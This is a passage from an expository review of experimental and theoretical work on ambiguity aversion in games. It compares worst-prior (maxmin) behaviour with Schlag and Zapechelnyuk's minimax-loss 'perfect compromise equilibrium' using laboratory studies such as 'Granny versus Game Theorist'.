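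A quarter of the subjects who were averse to neither risk nor ambiguity did not play A, their only reasonable action. Calford suggests that some people see ambiguity in other people's choices but not in draws from an urn. Mistakes would also explain this, as would doubts about whether the column player had thought the game through.

In a second treatment, new subjects played as the column player against someone from the first, after seeing that person's choices in the measuring games. All of them played X against opponents averse to neither risk nor ambiguity, compared with 92% against those averse only to ambiguity, 56% against those averse only to risk, and 30% against those averse to both. When subjects saw only the opponent's choice between the urns, 96% played X against a neutral opponent and 67% against an ambiguity-averse one (p = 0.03). This supports Kajii and Ui's argument that worst-case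 players matter even to people who do not share their attitude, although subjects reacted more strongly to signs of risk aversion.

Calford's design can distinguish ambiguity aversion from risk aversion, but not the worst-prior rule from milder kinds of ambiguity aversion, because a subject who fits any of the standard models could choose C. It also groups ambiguity seekers with neutral subjects.

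### Grandmothers, game theorists and safe options

In *Granny versus Game Theorist*, Eichberger, Kelsey and Schipper (2006) varied the opponent instead. They split 54 subjects in Bonn into three groups of 18. One group played twelve games against both an 84-year-old grandmother, who had found the experiment hard to understand, and a professor of game theory. Another group played only against the grandmother, and members of the third played against each other. All the opponents were real people.

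In the group that faced both the game theorist and the grandmother, 72% said the game theorist's behaviour was easier to guess, and subjects chose the safe action more often against the grandmother.

| Type of game | Safe action against the grandmother | Safe action against the game theorist | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players want to match a higher action | 36% | 21% | 0.11 |
| Players want to offset a higher action | 28% | 18% | 0.10 |
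| Two pure equilibria | 55% | 33% | 0.08 |

The differences all go in the predicted direction, but the evidence for each is weak. Subjects who faced only the grandmother also played much like those who faced another student, so comparing her with the professor may have made her seem more unpredictable.

Eichberger and colleagues also varied the payoffs. In one series of games, the safe action paid 25, 71, 86 or 97, while a risky action paid 100 unless the opponent made one particular choice, in which case it paid nothing. Subjects moved towards the safe action as it paid more, except in some of the games against the game theorist. This contradicts Nash equilibrium, in which the player is sure that the opponent will not make the damaging choice, but it is consistent with expected utility. Someone who puts the chance of that choice at 10% values the risky action at 90, and switches to the safe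 one when it pays more than that. Eichberger and colleagues assume, rather than test, that their subjects are ambiguity-averse, so the results cannot separate ambiguity aversion from ordinary beliefs that allow for some error.

*An Experimental Study on the Effect of Ambiguity in a Coordination Game* (Kelsey and le Roux, 2014) tested 80 subjects in New Delhi and Exeter. The column player could pick L, which paid 300 if the row player picked B and nothing otherwise, or M, which paid 100 if the row player picked T and nothing otherwise. A third option, R, paid x whatever the row player did, and x varied between 60 and 260 over six rounds. R is not part of any pure equilibrium at these values, and at 60 it is not part of a mixed one either. Column players still chose R quite often, while row players seemed to split evenly between T and B.

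Against that even split, L is worth 150 on average, so in the four rounds where x was 170 or more, a risk-neutral expected-utility player who guessed the split correctly would also choose R. The most informative round is the one where x was 60. Under any prior, either L or M is worth at least 75, so a risk-neutral expected-utility player would never choose R in that round, though risk aversion could still explain choosing it.

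Between rounds, the same subjects bet on Ellsberg's three-colour urn. They were generally unwilling to accept a smaller prize for betting on red, whose probability was known. Kelsey and le Roux found no significant correlation between avoiding ambiguity in the urn and choosing R in the game. A later experiment, in *Strategic ambiguity and decision-making* (Kelsey and le Roux, 2017), again found that ambiguity had a bigger effect in games than in urn problems, and subjects were ambiguity-loving when they decided alone. When a player benefits from others' high actions, pessimism means expecting low ones. The experiment confirmed the prediction that ambiguity then makes players do less if they want to match the others and more if they want to make up for them.

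### Behaviour that needs optimism

Eichberger and Kelsey revisit games that Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt published in 2001. In one, player 2 can take a safe 30 or choose among three options that pay up to 50 but could lose 100 or 250. The safe option is not part of any Nash equilibrium, yet about two thirds of subjects took it. In Eichberger and Kelsey's formula, it is the best choice whenever ε times a is at least 0.103, which requires only a little pessimism.

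Player 1's behaviour is harder to explain with the worst-prior rule. If player 2 takes the safe option, action B pays 30 and action T pays 10. The worst result of either action is 0, so a worst-case player who expects the safe option chooses B. But 68% of subjects chose T, which pays 200 if player 2 takes a particular gamble. Eichberger and Kelsey explain this with optimism. They use estimates from a study of financial choices by Michael Kilka and Martin Weber, in which ε averaged 0.52 and people gave the best and worst outcomes about equal weight.

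Ordinary beliefs would also explain these choices. About a quarter of player 2s took that gamble. Given how subjects actually played, T was worth almost three times as much as B, and the safe option was player 2's best choice.

The traveller's dilemma gives a clearer result. Two players each claim between 180 and 300 cents. Both receive the lower claim, except that the player who claimed more pays a penalty to the other. Each wants to undercut the other slightly, so both claim 180 in the only Nash equilibrium. Almost 80% of subjects claimed 185 or less when the penalty was 180, but almost 80% claimed 295 or more when it was 5. Pessimism cannot produce the high claims. If a is 1 in the formula, every claim above 180 has the same worst result, so the incentive to undercut remains and the equilibrium is still 180. Eichberger and Kelsey therefore need some optimism in their explanation.

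### When the state is ambiguous in the laboratory

In 1994 Colin Camerer and Risto Karjalainen ran strategic versions of Ellsberg's bets in which subjects were unsure of their opponents' payoffs. According to Eichberger and colleagues, a substantial fraction of the behaviour did not fit any ordinary probabilities over the opponents' types. This is evidence against expected utility, but it does not show that subjects followed the worst-prior rule in particular.

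Calford's urns give a rough upper limit on the number of worst-case players. The bet on the unknown urn paid only ten cents more, so a worst-case player should refuse it if the probability of red could be below 0.498. Yet 65% of the 116 subjects took it. Unless they thought red was the more likely colour, they were not worst-case players for that urn. Earlier studies with two urns found more ambiguity aversion, in 47% to 78% of subjects.

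The results of Baillon and colleagues suggest that some worst-case players may hedge between decisions and look neutral if only one randomly chosen decision counts. Calford tried to prevent this by choosing, before each session began, the game that would count.

### Is the very worst prior too extreme?

Schlag and Zapechelnyuk (2020), in *Compromise, Don't Optimize*, object that the worst-prior rule can lead to absurd behaviour. Suppose two firms compete on price, and one knows only that its rival's costs may be lower than its own. If its prior set includes a prior under which the rival certainly has lower costs, the worst case is that the rival undercuts any profitable price. The firm then expects to earn nothing whatever price it sets, and might as well shut down.

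A defender of the worst-case rule can reply that the firm's prior set is extreme, not the rule itself. If the firm is sure that the rival undercuts a given price with probability at most 0.8, it expects at least a fifth of the profit it would make by winning the sale, so it stays open. In Calford's game, a range from 0.36 to 0.64 is enough to make C attractive. Small prior sets can therefore explain a good deal of caution without assuming that players are extremely pessimistic.

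A theorist who can choose the set of priors after seeing how people behave can explain too much. Hartmann and Kelsey concede of their own model that "a theory that can model almost everything is not very convincing". They suggest restrictions, such as giving all players the same attitude or allowing only pure pessimism, but the theorist can still choose the size of the set.

An experimenter could measure each person's set of priors in one task and use it to predict their choices in another. Kelsey and le Roux's results suggest this will often fail, because choices about urns did not predict choices in games. The experimenter could also tell subjects which distributions are possible. Chen and colleagues did this in their auctions, and the early bids went against the worst-prior rule.

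### A rule that limits the largest loss

Schlag and Zapechelnyuk's alternative is *perfect compromise equilibrium*. Players still hold sets of priors, use full Bayesian updating and know each other's strategies. But they minimise their largest loss, as in Kasberger and Schlag's bidding rule, instead of maximising their worst-case payoff. The loss from a choice under a given prior is how much more the best choice under that prior would earn. With a single prior, the rule is the same as maximising expected utility. Schlag and Zapechelnyuk prove that every finite game has such an equilibrium.

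The player again chooses between T and B, and the probability of state 1 is between 0.3 and 0.7. If the player chooses T with probability q, the loss is 1.2q when state 1 has probability 0.3, where B is best, and 1.2(1 − q) when state 1 has probability 0.7, where T is best. Choosing q = ½ minimizes the largest possible loss.

| Probability of T | Worst expected payoff | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|
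| 1/3 (worst-prior rule) | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| 1/2 (compromise rule) | 1.8 | 0.6 |

The compromise player gives up some protection in the worst case to avoid missing too much in the best one.

The two rules sometimes agree. In Calford's game, if the probability of X lies within w of one half and the player cannot randomise, the largest loss is 22w from A or B and 1.5 + 11w from C. The player switches to C when w exceeds 0.14, which is also the threshold for a worst-case player, so we cannot use that game to tell which rule people follow.

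The games with a rising safe payment could distinguish worst-case players from compromise players. Perfect compromise equilibrium does not allow doubt about opponents' strategies, but one can apply its rule to that doubt. A worst-case player who considers every choice by the opponent possible takes the safe action even when it pays 25, because the risky one might pay nothing. A compromise player who may randomise takes the safe action 25% of the time when it pays 25 and 97% of the time when it pays 97. This gradual increase is closer to what Eichberger and colleagues observed, although differences in ordinary beliefs between subjects would also produce a gradual increase.

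Schlag and Zapechelnyuk's rule also allows some trade that the worst-prior rule discourages. If two people know only a range for an item's value to both of them, they trade with positive probability, because refusing every deal risks missing a good one.

The rule also has a weakness, because options that a player would never choose can change the decision. If the player does not randomise, T and B each have a largest loss of 1.2. A new option that pays 6 in state 1 and −4 in state 2 has a largest loss of 3.4, so the player rejects it. But it would be the best choice if the probability of state 1 were 0.7, so adding it raises B's largest loss to 1.4 and leaves T's at 1.2, and the player now prefers T. A worst-case player would still choose B, because B's lowest expected payoff does not depend on what else is available.
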